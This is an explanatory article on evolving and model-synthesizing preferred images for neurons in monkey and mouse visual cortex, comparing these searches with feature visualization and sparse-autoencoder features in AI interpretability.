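# Synthesized preferred stimuli in monkey visual cortex and their lessons for interpreting AI features

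## Preferred stimuli in the brain and in artificial networks

A preferred stimulus is the input that makes a neuron respond more strongly than any other input tried. Neuroscientists who study vision have long described cells by their preferred stimuli, such as a tilted edge for one cell in a monkey's brain and the outline of a hand for another. They have also used computers to draw pictures, show them to a monkey and redraw them according to how strongly a neuron fired. Since 2019, some of these searches have drawn the pictures with a neural network trained on photographs, which can produce a much wider range of images than earlier programs could. Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, also often describe a part of a network by the inputs that activate it most. In both fields, "preferred" refers only to the strength of the response,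 and a different set of inputs may yield a different preferred stimulus.

### Recording from visual cortex

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second, and experimenters usually measure it over a short window after an image appears. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, counted spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after each image appeared and subtracted the background firing.

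An electrode in the cortex picks up spikes from every neuron close enough to its tip. When spikes of one constant size and shape stand out, the experimenter can assign them to one cell, and the recording is called single-unit. When the spikes of several cells can't be told apart, the recording is multi-unit, and the preferred stimulus is the image that produces the largest summed response from those cells. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) found that neighboring cells respond to similar features but often peak at slightly different ones, so the best image for a multi-unit site may not be the best image for any single cell.

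Signals from the eye reach the cortex mainly at V1, at the back of the head, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), on the underside of the temporal lobe. Monkeys that have lost the front part of IT on both sides have severe trouble learning to recognize objects by sight. Each neuron along this route responds to stimuli in only part of the visual field, called its receptive field, and these fields get larger from one stage to the next. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) reported a median field of 409 square degrees in the front part of IT, about 20 degrees on a side. Fields measured with the same apparatus in V1 and the areas just beyond it were under one square degree.

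The effective stimuli also grow more complicated, from oriented edges in V1 to curved contours in V4 and whole shapes in IT. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that networks trained to classify photographs loosely follow the same order. Activity in their early layers predicts V1 responses well, middle layers best predict V4 responses, and late layers predict IT responses. The match is partial, but it lets researchers test a method on artificial units before using it in monkeys.

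### Why nobody can test every image

Ponce and colleagues count $2^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{3{,}010}$, possible images in a patch of 100 by 100 pixels where each pixel is black or white. They put the number at about $10^{24{,}082}$ for grayscale and about $10^{72{,}247}$ for color. In their experiments, each image and the blank after it took 200 to 300 milliseconds, so they could show at most 54,000 images in three hours without a pause.

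Nearly all of those patches look like television static, so it makes sense to use only photographs, but there are still too many of those to show. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) used a version of ImageNet, a standard research collection, with 1,431,167 pictures. Showing each of them once, at the faster of the two speeds above, would take about 80 hours. Random sampling is a poor substitute. When Xiao and Kreiman tried it on artificial units, the best response in the sample rose only about as fast as the logarithm of the sample size, so each tenfold increase in the number of pictures raised the best response by roughly the same amount.

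### Searches before image generators

For decades investigators chose the stimuli themselves, and they made one of their best-known findings by accident. Gross and colleagues had failed to drive one IT neuron with any of their light patterns, but when they waved a hand at the screen, the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours showing it paper cutouts. The more a cutout looked to the experimenters like the shadow of a monkey's hand, the better it worked, and no simple physical dimension explained the ranking. Cutouts with fingers pointing up or sideways were effective, while those with fingers pointing down hardly worked at all. At least three other cells fired more to complex colored pictures, such as photographs of faces or trees, than to the usual slits of light. The group never worked out which features of those pictures mattered.

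A later survey by Desimone, Albright, Gross and colleagues (1984), *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, provided better evidence for face cells. It used stimuli ranging from plain edges and bars to models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Some neurons responded selectively to hands or to faces. Their responses depended on the arrangement of many features and stayed selective when the stimulus changed size or position. But many of the responsive neurons responded well to almost every stimulus tested. Such a neuron still has a preferred stimulus, the one that produces its largest response, but a reader would learn very little from knowing what it is.

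A hand-picked set of stimuli cannot reveal a preference for something nobody thought to include. Gross and colleagues acknowledged this and called their usual set "impoverished", even compared with the things that matter to a monkey. They might have recorded their most famous cell as unresponsive if they had not waved a hand.

Tanaka's group wanted to know which part of an object made a cell respond. They recorded from a cell while showing a monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, then filmed the models that made the cell respond and picked the view that drew the strongest response. They used a computer to simplify that image step by step while they monitored the cell's firing rate. They called the simplest version that still produced the full response the cell's critical feature. For one cell, they reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a projection below it.

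Another cell fired most to a model pear, and its critical feature was a rounded knob joined to a rounded body by a smooth, concave neck. The follow-up tests show how much this method can establish:

| Change to the simplified pear | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Body alone, or knob alone | No response |
| Square knob in place of the round one | Response disappeared |
| Body cut in half | Down 51% |
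| Neck with sharp corners, or a straight neck | Down 78% or 85% |
| Projection made wider or longer | Little change |

After studying hundreds of cells, Tanaka concluded that most neurons in this part of IT need "moderately complex" features, which are more complex than an orientation or a color but simpler than a whole object. However, the procedure only simplifies one starting object in ways that an experimenter chooses, so it never tests features that the object lacks. It also doesn't look for images that evoke a stronger response than the starting object, although Ponce and colleagues cite several studies in which neurons fired more to distorted versions of a good stimulus than to the original. For some cells, the procedure fails. Of five face-selective cells that Tanaka's group recorded along one electrode track, only one kept its response when they reduced the face to eyes and a nose,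 and they found no simpler stimulus for the other four.

In V1, an experimenter can avoid choosing objects by showing random noise and averaging the patterns that came just before each spike. These averages miss nonlinear responses, and according to Ponce and colleagues they have been of little use in higher areas. Charles Connor's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University found another way to avoid relying on the experimenter's guesses, using the neurons' responses to decide what to show next.

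Yamane, Carlson and colleagues, in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (2008), used a genetic algorithm, a search that makes new candidates from old ones according to a score. They began with 50 random solid shapes, each a deformed ellipsoid, and ranked them by the neuron's firing rate. The next 50 were altered versions of earlier shapes plus a few new random ones. Most neurons went through eight to ten such generations. The group took parents from every level of the ranking but changed the high-ranked ones less, so they sampled most densely where the neuron fired most while still recording what made it stop firing. They were not looking for a single best stimulus because, they argued, it cannot by itself reveal what shape information a neuron encodes.

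They then fitted each neuron's responses with a model built from pieces of surface, each described by its curvature, orientation and position. When time allowed, they repeated the search from new random shapes. For one neuron, the two runs produced objects that differed overall but shared sharp points and indentations at the upper right. The model fitted to each run predicted responses in the other, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. But only 95 of the 250 neurons yielded models that passed the statistical tests, and those models explained on average 32% of the variance that any model could have explained.

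Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues, in *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4* (2011), used an adaptive search over contours to study 165 neurons in V4 and found that responses were biased toward sharp convex or concave bends.

A shape space like this has named axes, so a result can be stated as "this cell responds to a ridge facing the viewer", but somebody has to choose the axes first. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) cite Yamane's work as an example of choosing an image parameter by intuition, without principled knowledge of how the neurons divide up objects. The solid shapes had shading and depth but only one color per neuron, and neither they nor the V4 contours could depict fur or a pair of eyes. If a cell needed any of these missing features, the search would still return whichever available shape drove the cell most strongly.

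### Units, directions and features in AI

An artificial network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to it and outputs one number, its activation, which is analogous to a neuron's firing rate. For an input $x$, a layer with $d$ units outputs a list of $d$ activations, $h(x) = (h_1(x), \dots, h_d(x))$.

Interpretability researchers often study directions rather than single units. A direction is a fixed set of weights $v$ for combining the units of a layer, and the activation along it is $v \cdot h(x) = v_1 h_1(x) + \dots + v_d h_d(x)$. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Researchers study directions because one unit may respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common, which they call polysemanticity. A proposed explanation is superposition, in which each feature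 has its own direction and the directions overlap, so the network can store more features than it has units.

Visual neurons present the same puzzle. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, note that a single neuron might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They consider superposition as an explanation, but also the simpler possibility that the pictures share a small local pattern that people overlook.

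A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find useful directions automatically. It rewrites $h(x)$ as a much longer list of numbers $a_j(x)$, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here each $d_j$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant, and $a_j(x)$ is the activation of SAE feature $j$. Training favors accurate reconstruction with few active features. Each feature is initially identified only by its index, so researchers have to find out what activates it.

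There are two common ways to start. One is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the few inputs that activate the unit most, called the top-activating examples. The other is feature visualization, which synthesizes an input. In the version that *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* (2019) describes, the program starts from a random image, uses backpropagation to calculate how to change it to activate the unit more, makes the change and repeats.

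Xiao and Kreiman directly compared photographs with synthesized images, using an output unit trained to detect goldfish. Their synthesis method used only the unit's activations, without backpropagation. The highest activation among 10,000 random ImageNet photographs was 30.67, and the best photograph in all of ImageNet, a goldfish, reached 40.55. A synthesized image reached 72.42 after a search that also used 10,000 images.

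### One maximization problem

All of these searches, in monkeys and in machines, are attempts at the same problem:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in S} f(x)$$

The function $f$ gives the response to input $x$: a mean firing rate, the activation of a unit or direction, or $a_j(x)$ for an SAE feature. $S$ is the set of inputs the search can reach. For Gross it was whatever was at hand in the laboratory, for Tanaka the simplifications of one object, and for Yamane the shapes that a deformed ellipsoid can take. The goldfish unit has one $f$ but three different best images because $S$ changed twice, so a preferred stimulus reported without its $S$ is an incomplete result. The 10,000 photographs belong to ImageNet, so their best score could not exceed the best score in the full collection. Neither the photographs nor the synthesized images contain the other set, so only the experiment could show which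 would score higher.

A search tests only a small part even of $S$, and the stimulus it finds is strong but seldom proven to be the maximum. Ponce and colleagues concede that they may not have found the global optimum for any cell, and they doubt that a neuron must have only one.

The two fields differ in their access to $f$. An AI researcher who has the network's weights can compute $f$ and its gradient (how $f$ changes with each pixel) exactly, as often as needed. A neuroscientist gets a few thousand noisy measurements and no gradient, and $f$ itself may change over time. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, report that the tuning of face-selective cells can shift rapidly from a code for detecting a broad category to one for telling individuals apart. The definition of $f$ then has to specify the time window in which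 the experimenter counts spikes.

In 2019, Ponce and colleagues mainly changed $S$. They replaced the hand-built shape space with a generator, a trained network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a color picture, and used a genetic algorithm to search over those lists. The idea of using a neuron's responses to guide the search came from Connor's laboratory. The generator came from AI, where Nguyen and colleagues had used it in 2016 to synthesize images for artificial units.

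When a generator produces the stimuli, $S$ results from its training on photographs, and the limits of $S$ are much harder to see than those of a box of paper cutouts. How much of a synthesized picture comes from the generator, and how much from the neuron or AI feature under study? Would the picture be the same in another run, on another day or with another generator? If the picture looks like a face, is that enough to call the target a face cell or a face feature, given that selectivity depends on weak responses as well as strong ones?

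## How a neuron's firing steers an image generator

Ponce and colleagues named their method XDream, after DeepDream, a Google program that alters pictures to excite units in an artificial network. In XDream, a generator draws pictures, a neuron in a monkey's brain responds to them, and an optimizer uses the firing rates to choose what the generator draws next. One complete run of this loop is called an evolution.

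Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox built the generator, DeePSim. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations in a late layer of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. Those 4,096 numbers are the latent code. The generator produces a 256-by-256-pixel picture even from a code that no photograph would produce, and the same code always gives the same picture. Most of the pictures don't look like photographs, and many contain no complete object.

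### One generation, step by step

An evolution in the 2019 experiments went as follows:

1. The group made 40 gray textures from photographs of objects and found a code for each one, from which DeePSim drew a blurred version of the texture.
2. The monkey looked at a small dot, for drops of water or juice, while the pictures appeared over the site's receptive field. Each picture was three degrees of visual angle wide and stayed on for 100 milliseconds, with a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds after it.
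3. The computer scored each code by the firing rate 70 to 200 milliseconds after its picture appeared, minus the background rate. Each score came from a single presentation.
4. The 10 codes with the highest scores went into the next generation unchanged.
5. The computer bred 30 new codes from pairs of parents. A new code took 75% of its numbers from one parent and 25% from the other. Each number then had a one-in-four chance of a mutation, a random change drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75.

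The chance that code $i$ became a parent depended on its score:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{0.5 z_i}}{\sum_j e^{0.5 z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response to picture $i$ exceeded its generation's average. A picture two standard deviations above average was about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one, so average pictures were still sometimes chosen. The loop ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 synthetic pictures, over one to three hours.

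### Searching without a gradient

Backpropagation requires the strength of every connection between the picture and the neuron, which nobody knows for a monkey's brain. Changing one number in the code at a time and measuring the firing rate would be impractical. A single step of that search would take more than 4,096 presentations, about 40% of the number used in the longest evolution, and the neuron's variability would hide the effect of each small change.

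The genetic algorithm requires only a ranking of the pictures by how strongly the neuron responded. If a higher value at one position in the code tends to produce a stronger response, codes with high values there become parents more often, and the average value at that position gradually rises over the generations. Values at positions that don't affect the response drift at random. Each set of 40 pictures is therefore a very crude test of all 4,096 positions at once, and selection adds up the results. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, found that the mixing of two parents matters little. Their searches on artificial units did about as well over a wide range of inheritance fractions, but failed without mutation or selection.

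The genetic algorithm, though crude, holds up well when responses are noisy. In their 2020 tests on artificial units, Xiao and Kreiman compared it with two alternatives, one of which estimates the slope of the response from pairs of pictures on opposite sides of the current code. In the late layers of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, both alternatives beat the genetic algorithm when the units responded identically every time. When the researchers replaced each activation with a random spike count, as a real neuron would give, the slope method did worst in every layer, and the genetic algorithm did at least as well as both alternatives.

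### A better optimizer

Later monkey experiments adopted neither alternative. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, tested 12 optimizers on artificial units, with a limit of 3,000 pictures per search. The best was the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which reached on average 70% of the highest activation any search found for the same unit, compared with 14% for random sampling of codes.

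CMA-ES keeps one center code $m$ instead of a population of parents. In each generation it scatters new codes around the center:

$$c_i = m + \sigma \varepsilon_i$$

The random vector $\varepsilon_i$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $C$, and $\sigma$ is the step size. After the neuron has responded, the center moves to a weighted average of the codes that drew the strongest responses. The algorithm then adjusts $\sigma$ according to how far the center has moved in recent generations, and it is meant to stretch $C$ along directions that have increased the neuron's firing.

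In simulations, CMA-ES reached activations 67% higher on average than the genetic algorithm used in the 2019 monkey experiments. Its lead was 96% without noise and 46% at the highest noise level. Wang and Ponce then ran both optimizers in 14 paired experiments on sites in V1, V4 and IT of two monkeys. Neither optimizer raised the firing rate in two of the experiments. In the other 12, the last generation of images from CMA-ES evoked 44% more firing than the last from the genetic algorithm, close to the lead in the noisy simulations.

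Different optimizers can therefore find quite different "best" responses for the same site and generator. The pictures Ponce and colleagues published in 2019 were probably not the best DeePSim could have produced for those cells, although some of their evolutions ran several times longer than the usual 1,000 to 3,000 presentations, which would have narrowed the gap.

CMA-ES succeeds because of the geometry of the codes, not because it adapts the covariance matrix $C$ it is named after. In DeePSim, the length of a code mainly sets the contrast of the picture, and its direction sets the pattern. As the center of the cloud moves away from zero, a step of the same size turns the code through a smaller angle, so the search goes from large changes of pattern to small refinements. The average angle between two codes in the same generation fell from 90 degrees at the start to about 29 at the end.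 $C$ barely changes during a search because the standard settings update it very slowly in 4,096 dimensions. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues differed by less than 0.3% at the end, so the cloud was still almost perfectly round.

Wang and Ponce tested this explanation by building an optimizer that fixes the length of the code, leaves out the covariance updates and shrinks the angle on a schedule. It beat every version of CMA-ES on noiseless units but had no advantage on noisy ones, which limits its use with real neurons.

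### Firing rates in inferotemporal cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 evolutions on single-unit and multi-unit sites in the IT cortex of six monkeys. The average response to the synthetic pictures rose significantly in 45 of the evolutions. The average gain per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second.

The group also used whole electrode arrays to guide the search, scoring each picture by the average response of up to 32 sites. In the three monkeys tested, the median gains were 9.4, 30.7 and 27.8 spikes per second, and 61%, 93% and 99.5% of individual sites fired more. One picture can thus increase firing at many neighboring sites at once, more so in some animals than in others.

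The evolved pictures' advantage over photographs was less consistent than the rise in firing. The strongest response to an evolved picture was significantly higher than the strongest response to a photograph in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. At one site in monkey Ge, photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown drew 4 more spikes per second than the evolved pictures, a difference of 3.7% of the site's maximum rate.

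The set of natural photographs was also small. In many sessions it had only 108 pictures, including faces, bodies and places, and in others it had 2,550. For 24 sites, the experiment therefore supports the claim that the search found pictures that evoked stronger responses than those in a modest, hand-assembled collection, but it doesn't show that the neurons respond more to synthetic pictures than to anything in the natural world.

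Later experiments with CMA-ES covered more of the visual pathway, and their results for IT were more mixed. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports 252 evolutions in two monkeys. The table gives the share of evolutions whose final pictures produced significantly more firing than each of two comparison sets.

| Area | Beat the first generation (monkey A, monkey B) | Beat the reference images (monkey A, monkey B) |
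|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 96.6%, 91.4% | 96.6%, 88.6% |
| V4 | 85.7%, 93.3% | 78.6%, 66.7% |
| IT | 71.4%, 83.3% | 61.4%, 55.0% |

Sites in IT also took longer to reach half of the maximum response, with a median of about 17 generations compared with 11 or 12 in V1/V2. In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce succeeded with DeePSim in all 10 attempts in V1 and 37 of 38 in V4, but only 67 of 106 in posterior IT. The 45 successes out of 46 from 2019 therefore don't reliably indicate how often an evolution in IT works. The rates are only roughly comparable, because the three groups of experiments used different criteria for success and may have differed in the quality of their sites.

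### What the reference images are for

A firing rate can rise during an evolution for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as the electrode shifting toward a cell or the animal becoming more alert. Ponce and colleagues had to drop the first 15 generations of one session because the electrode's isolation of the neuron had changed. In two other sessions, they dropped 17 and 35 generations after adjusting the threshold for counting a signal as a spike.

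The experimenters mixed the same 40 reference images into every generation, so any change in the response to them must come from the animal or the recording. If the response to the synthetic pictures rose by 50 spikes per second and the response to the reference images rose by 45, the evolution would have achieved very little. In the actual data, the average change for the reference images ranged from −11 to +9 spikes per second across animals. For Ri-10, a single unit in posterior IT, the fitted curve rose by 51.5 spikes per second for the synthetic pictures and fell by 15.5 for the reference images.

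Rose and colleagues saw small median losses in firing rate, of 2.0 to 6.7 spikes per second, in every area of both monkeys. They attribute these losses to adaptation, the weakening of a neuron's response under repeated stimulation. If adaptation also weakened the responses to the synthetic pictures, the measured gains are somewhat too small.

Reference images that barely excite a site are poor detectors of adaptation, because they draw almost no spikes whether or not the neuron has adapted. Rose and colleagues chose images that already drove each site strongly. These images were better for monitoring adaptation but also harder for synthesized images to beat, which is one reason the percentages in the last column of the table are lower. The 2026 experiments used just ten fixed images, only to check stability.

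### Tests where the answer was known

Nobody knows the true preferred stimulus of an IT neuron, so researchers cannot tell from a rising firing rate how close a search came to it. Several tests used targets whose preferred stimulus was at least partly known.

Artificial units allow a much larger comparison with photographs. Ponce and colleagues took 100 random units from each of four CaffeNet layers, evolved 10,000 pictures for each unit, and compared the results with all of ImageNet. Most evolved pictures activated their unit more strongly than any photograph did. For the unit that detects honeycombs, the evolved picture produced about 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the comparison on five other network designs and on a network trained to recognize places. Evolved pictures activated units significantly more than the best photograph in every layer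 tested, except the early layers of two of the designs.

Noise weakened these results. The researchers simulated units that fire about 20 spikes to a good picture, with the count varying randomly between presentations. The search still beat all of ImageNet for units in a middle and a late layer of CaffeNet. But for units in the output layer, which are the most selective, it did no better than 10,000 random photographs. With noise added, these output units are the ones that most resemble neurons far along the visual pathway.

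Even without noise, the search can stop before it finds the image that, of all those the generator can produce, activates a unit most. When Xiao and Kreiman started the search from the 20 photographs that activated a unit most, units in the later layers reached higher activations than they did from random starts.

In the first layer of CaffeNet, a unit adds up weighted pixel values, so its best possible picture can be calculated from the weights. The pictures evolved for these units resembled the calculated ones. For a harder test, Ponce and colleagues built artificial "neurons" that each preferred a single target image, such as a Monet painting or a photograph of Neptune, and responded more strongly the closer a picture came to it. The genetic algorithm received only this one number per picture, and it produced recognizable versions of the targets. Part of the remaining blur probably came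 from how the test measured the distance between a picture and its target.

This test is easier than working with a real neuron in one respect. The constructed unit gives a better score to any picture that is slightly closer to its target, even when the picture is still far from it. A selective neuron may barely respond to any picture in the first generation, which gives the optimizer almost no basis for choosing among them.

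Xiao and Kreiman also built units with an excitatory center and a suppressive ring around it, an arrangement found in real visual neurons. At several sizes, the evolved patterns filled the center and left the ring empty. For a unit that preferred horizontal lines in the center and vertical lines around them, the search recovered both preferences.

Ponce and colleagues could test the method in a living brain using V1, where gratings (striped patterns) reveal the orientation a neuron prefers. They ran six evolutions at four V1 sites in a seventh monkey and showed gratings among the synthetic pictures. They then cropped each evolved picture to the receptive field and measured how strongly each orientation was present. The orientation content of the crop correlated with the site's measured tuning at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. The correlation was individually significant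 in five of the six evolutions.

This is good evidence that the neurons, and not only the generator, shaped the pictures. But it covers only orientation, and only in a central cutout about 0.8 degrees wide in a three-degree picture, or roughly 7% of the area. It doesn't show whether the rest of the picture mattered to the site.

### Selection on noise

A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same picture is shown, so an optimizer that ranks pictures after one presentation partly selects those that happened to get high counts. Wang and Ponce tested the extreme case by running CMA-ES on scores that were pure noise. The center code still moved steadily away from its starting point, along a path that looked as smooth and regular as in a real experiment. A picture's gradual change into something distinctive is therefore no evidence that a neuron guided it.

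Even random changes to the image code can raise the firing rate. The code vector gets longer as it drifts, longer vectors produce images with higher contrast, and visual neurons usually respond more to high contrast. Comparing the last generation of images with the first cannot separate this effect from the neuron's selectivity for a pattern. A useful control would be to show the same recording site images from a noise-driven run with codes of the same length.

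Noise also inflates the score of the winner. Imagine a generation of 40 pictures that are all equally effective, with a true mean response of $\mu$, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ of 10 spikes per second. After one presentation each, the expected score of the apparent best is

$$E[\max(r_1, \dots, r_{40})] \approx \mu + 2.16\,\sigma_{\text{noise}} \approx \mu + 22$$

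The winner seems to beat the others by a wide margin although it is no better than they are. The average score of the top 10 is also too high, by about 12 spikes per second. These errors assume noise of 10 spikes per second, which is modest. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, as in the simulations above, a neuron that fires at 50 spikes per second has noise of about 20 spikes per second in a 130-millisecond window, and the winner's score is then too high by about 42 spikes per second.

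The main result from 2019 largely avoids this problem. Ponce and colleagues tracked the average response to all 40 pictures in each generation, and those pictures were chosen before the responses were recorded. The 10 surviving codes are also scored again in the next generation, so a picture that survived by luck will often drop out.

The comparison of the best evolved picture with the best photograph is more vulnerable to noise, because it used the highest responses from single presentations. An evolution of 210 generations allowed 8,400 reference presentations, which is about 78 for each picture in the small natural set but only about three for each picture in the large one. The late generations contained hundreds of synthetic pictures that were similar and about equally effective. With noise of 10 spikes per second, the highest of three responses exceeds the true mean by about 8 spikes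 per second, and the highest of 400 by about 30. This difference in the number of presentations may account for part of the margin in some of the 24 wins.

The criterion in the 2026 experiments has a milder version of the same weakness. Wang and Ponce counted an evolution as successful if any two consecutive generations drew significantly more firing than the first two. Because a session of up to 60 generations contains many such pairs, the rate of chance successes is higher than the significance threshold of 0.01.

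Choosing the winning pictures first and then showing them again gives an average response that isn't inflated by selection, because the new responses played no part in the choice. Ten repeats also reduce the noise in that average from 10 spikes per second to about 3. Showing every picture ten times during the search would require 400 presentations per generation instead of 40, and would still overestimate the winner's response by about 7 spikes per second. Xiao and Kreiman found that repeating pictures during the search helped only the slope-estimating method. For the genetic algorithm, it was better to use the presentations for new pictures and leave the repeats until afterward.

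Two days after the evolution, Ponce and colleagues retested unit Ri-10 with the top synthetic picture from each of the 210 generations, along with 2,550 photographs, repeating each image 10 to 12 times. Pictures from late generations still drew larger responses than pictures from early ones, so the improvement was not an accident of single presentations or of one day's recording. Picking the single best of the 210 from this second round would bring back some of the selection bias, about 8 spikes per second in the example with equal pictures. Comparing groups chosen in advance is safer, and the researchers also did this by averaging the winners of the first ten generations and of the last ten.

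## Synthesizing images from a fitted model of the neuron

An evolutionary search has to start again for every new recording site, and each step uses up image presentations. Alternatively, the experimenter can record responses to thousands of ordinary photographs, fit a network that predicts those responses, and then search for a better image using the network, where each trial takes almost no time and the gradient is available. The network is called a digital twin of the recorded neuron, and the image that maximizes its predicted response is called the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI. The experimenter can then show the MEI to the animal to test whether it strongly excites the real neuron.

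### Fitting the twin

A twin has a core, which is an image-processing network that all the recorded neurons share, and a separate readout for each neuron. The readout takes the core's activations at one position in the image and combines them into a predicted response:

$$\hat f_n(x) = g\big(w_n \cdot \phi_{p_n}(x) + b_n\big)$$

Here $\phi_{p_n}(x)$ is the list of core activations at position $p_n$, which should end up in neuron $n$'s receptive field. The weights $w_n$ and the constant $b_n$ are specific to that neuron, and the function $g$ keeps the prediction positive. A few thousand noisy responses from one neuron are too few to train an image network from scratch. Experimenters can instead train a shared core on pooled data from many neurons, or use one already trained on photographs.

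The fit minimizes $\hat r - r \log \hat r$, summed over images and neurons, where $r$ is the recorded response and $\hat r$ is the predicted response. Each term is smallest when $\hat r = r$.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used layers of networks already trained to classify photographs as the cores of their models. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two macaques in each area, and showed between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session. For V1 they took the first layer of ConvNeXt and adjusted its weights to fit the recordings. For V4 they took a middle layer of ResNet50, left its weights unchanged and fitted only the readouts. This difference mattered when they came to check the results.

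### From the twin to an image

Higher contrast alone can raise the predicted response, so the search holds contrast fixed:

$$\text{MEI}_n = \arg\max_{x} \hat f_n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert_2 = c$$

If each entry of $x$ is one pixel's deviation from the average gray, the norm $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. For an image with $P$ pixels, fixing the norm at $c$ fixes the root-mean-square contrast at $c/\sqrt{P}$. This constraint doesn't remove every effect of contrast. A reviewer of the 2026 paper pointed out that equal norms properly control for contrast only if the neuron responds linearly, and the group softened its claim.

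The search applies feature visualization to the fitted model, starting from random noise. Karantzas and colleagues took 256 steps per image, and also minimized the model's predicted response to find images that suppress a neuron. For V4, they fixed the amounts of coarse and fine detail at the average of 10,000 photographs but let the search rearrange that detail. Constraints like these define the set $S$ of images the search can reach, as the generator does in an evolution experiment.

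### Mouse V1

In 2019 a team led from Baylor College of Medicine ran the whole procedure in mice and called it an inception loop. They recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice using two-photon imaging, which tracks a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. Each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times. The team trained a small three-layer core on these responses, computed MEIs for 150 neurons per mouse, and showed each MEI 20 times on later days.

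The team compared the MEIs with several kinds of control image, all matched for brightness and contrast. One was the neuron's linear receptive field, obtained from a twin without the nonlinear steps in its core. Another was the best Gabor patch, a blurred patch of stripes that is the ideal stimulus in textbook models of V1. The team also used the twin to pick the most exciting of 5,000 new photographs, shown both in full and masked to the size and position of the MEI.

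| Control image | Neurons | MEI stronger | MEI significantly stronger | Control significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, full field | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and the Gabor comparison is good evidence that these details affect the neurons' responses. The team chose the images before the second recording, so the averages don't have the selection bias that inflates the best score in an evolutionary search.

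The other comparisons need more care. The team had chosen neurons whose responses the nonlinear twin predicted much better than the linear one did, which favors the MEI in the first row. The remaining rows come from a single mouse. The team also used the twin to choose the photographs, so a photograph for which it predicted too weak a response might have beaten the MEI. The masked photographs often closely resembled the MEIs, and only about a third of the neurons responded significantly more to the synthetic image.

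### Controlling sites in monkey V4 and IT

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, applied the same idea to monkey V4. They drove targeted sites beyond their naturally occurring level of firing. They also aimed to control sites independently, for example by driving one while keeping the others' firing low, and they report independent control of whole populations, even among sites with overlapping receptive fields.

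The second goal is much harder when the sites' receptive fields overlap, because the same part of the image then has to excite one site without exciting its neighbor. If the fields are separate, the experimenter can put a strong pattern in one and leave the other gray. Bashivan and colleagues call the method "not yet perfect", and they expected more accurate models to give more accurate control.

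Later work from DiCarlo's laboratory measured the shortfall in IT. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded typically ten sites on one day, fitted a model overnight and tested its images on the next. They altered the pixels of existing photographs instead of starting from noise. If $\Delta$ is the change in the responses of all the sites and $u$ is the direction in which the experimenter wants to move them, the search amounts to

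$$\max\; u \cdot \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta - (u \cdot \Delta)\,u \rVert \le \beta$$

To drive one site alone, the experimenter sets $u$ to 1 for that site and 0 for the rest. The constraint keeps the side effect on everything else within $\beta$, the amount the experimenter will tolerate. The group expressed both the side effect and $\beta$ in units of $\sigma$, a measure of how much the sites' responses normally vary, and scaled the side effect so that populations of different sizes could be compared.

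In one experiment with seven sites and 50 photographs, they targeted three of the sites in turn:

| Target | Range for unaltered photographs (spikes per second) | Average for altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| Site 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| Site 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

At the first two sites, the altered photographs drew more firing on average than the best of the 50 originals. Firing at site 3 also rose a great deal, but its average stayed just below the site's maximum for natural images. Firing at the other sites typically changed very little.

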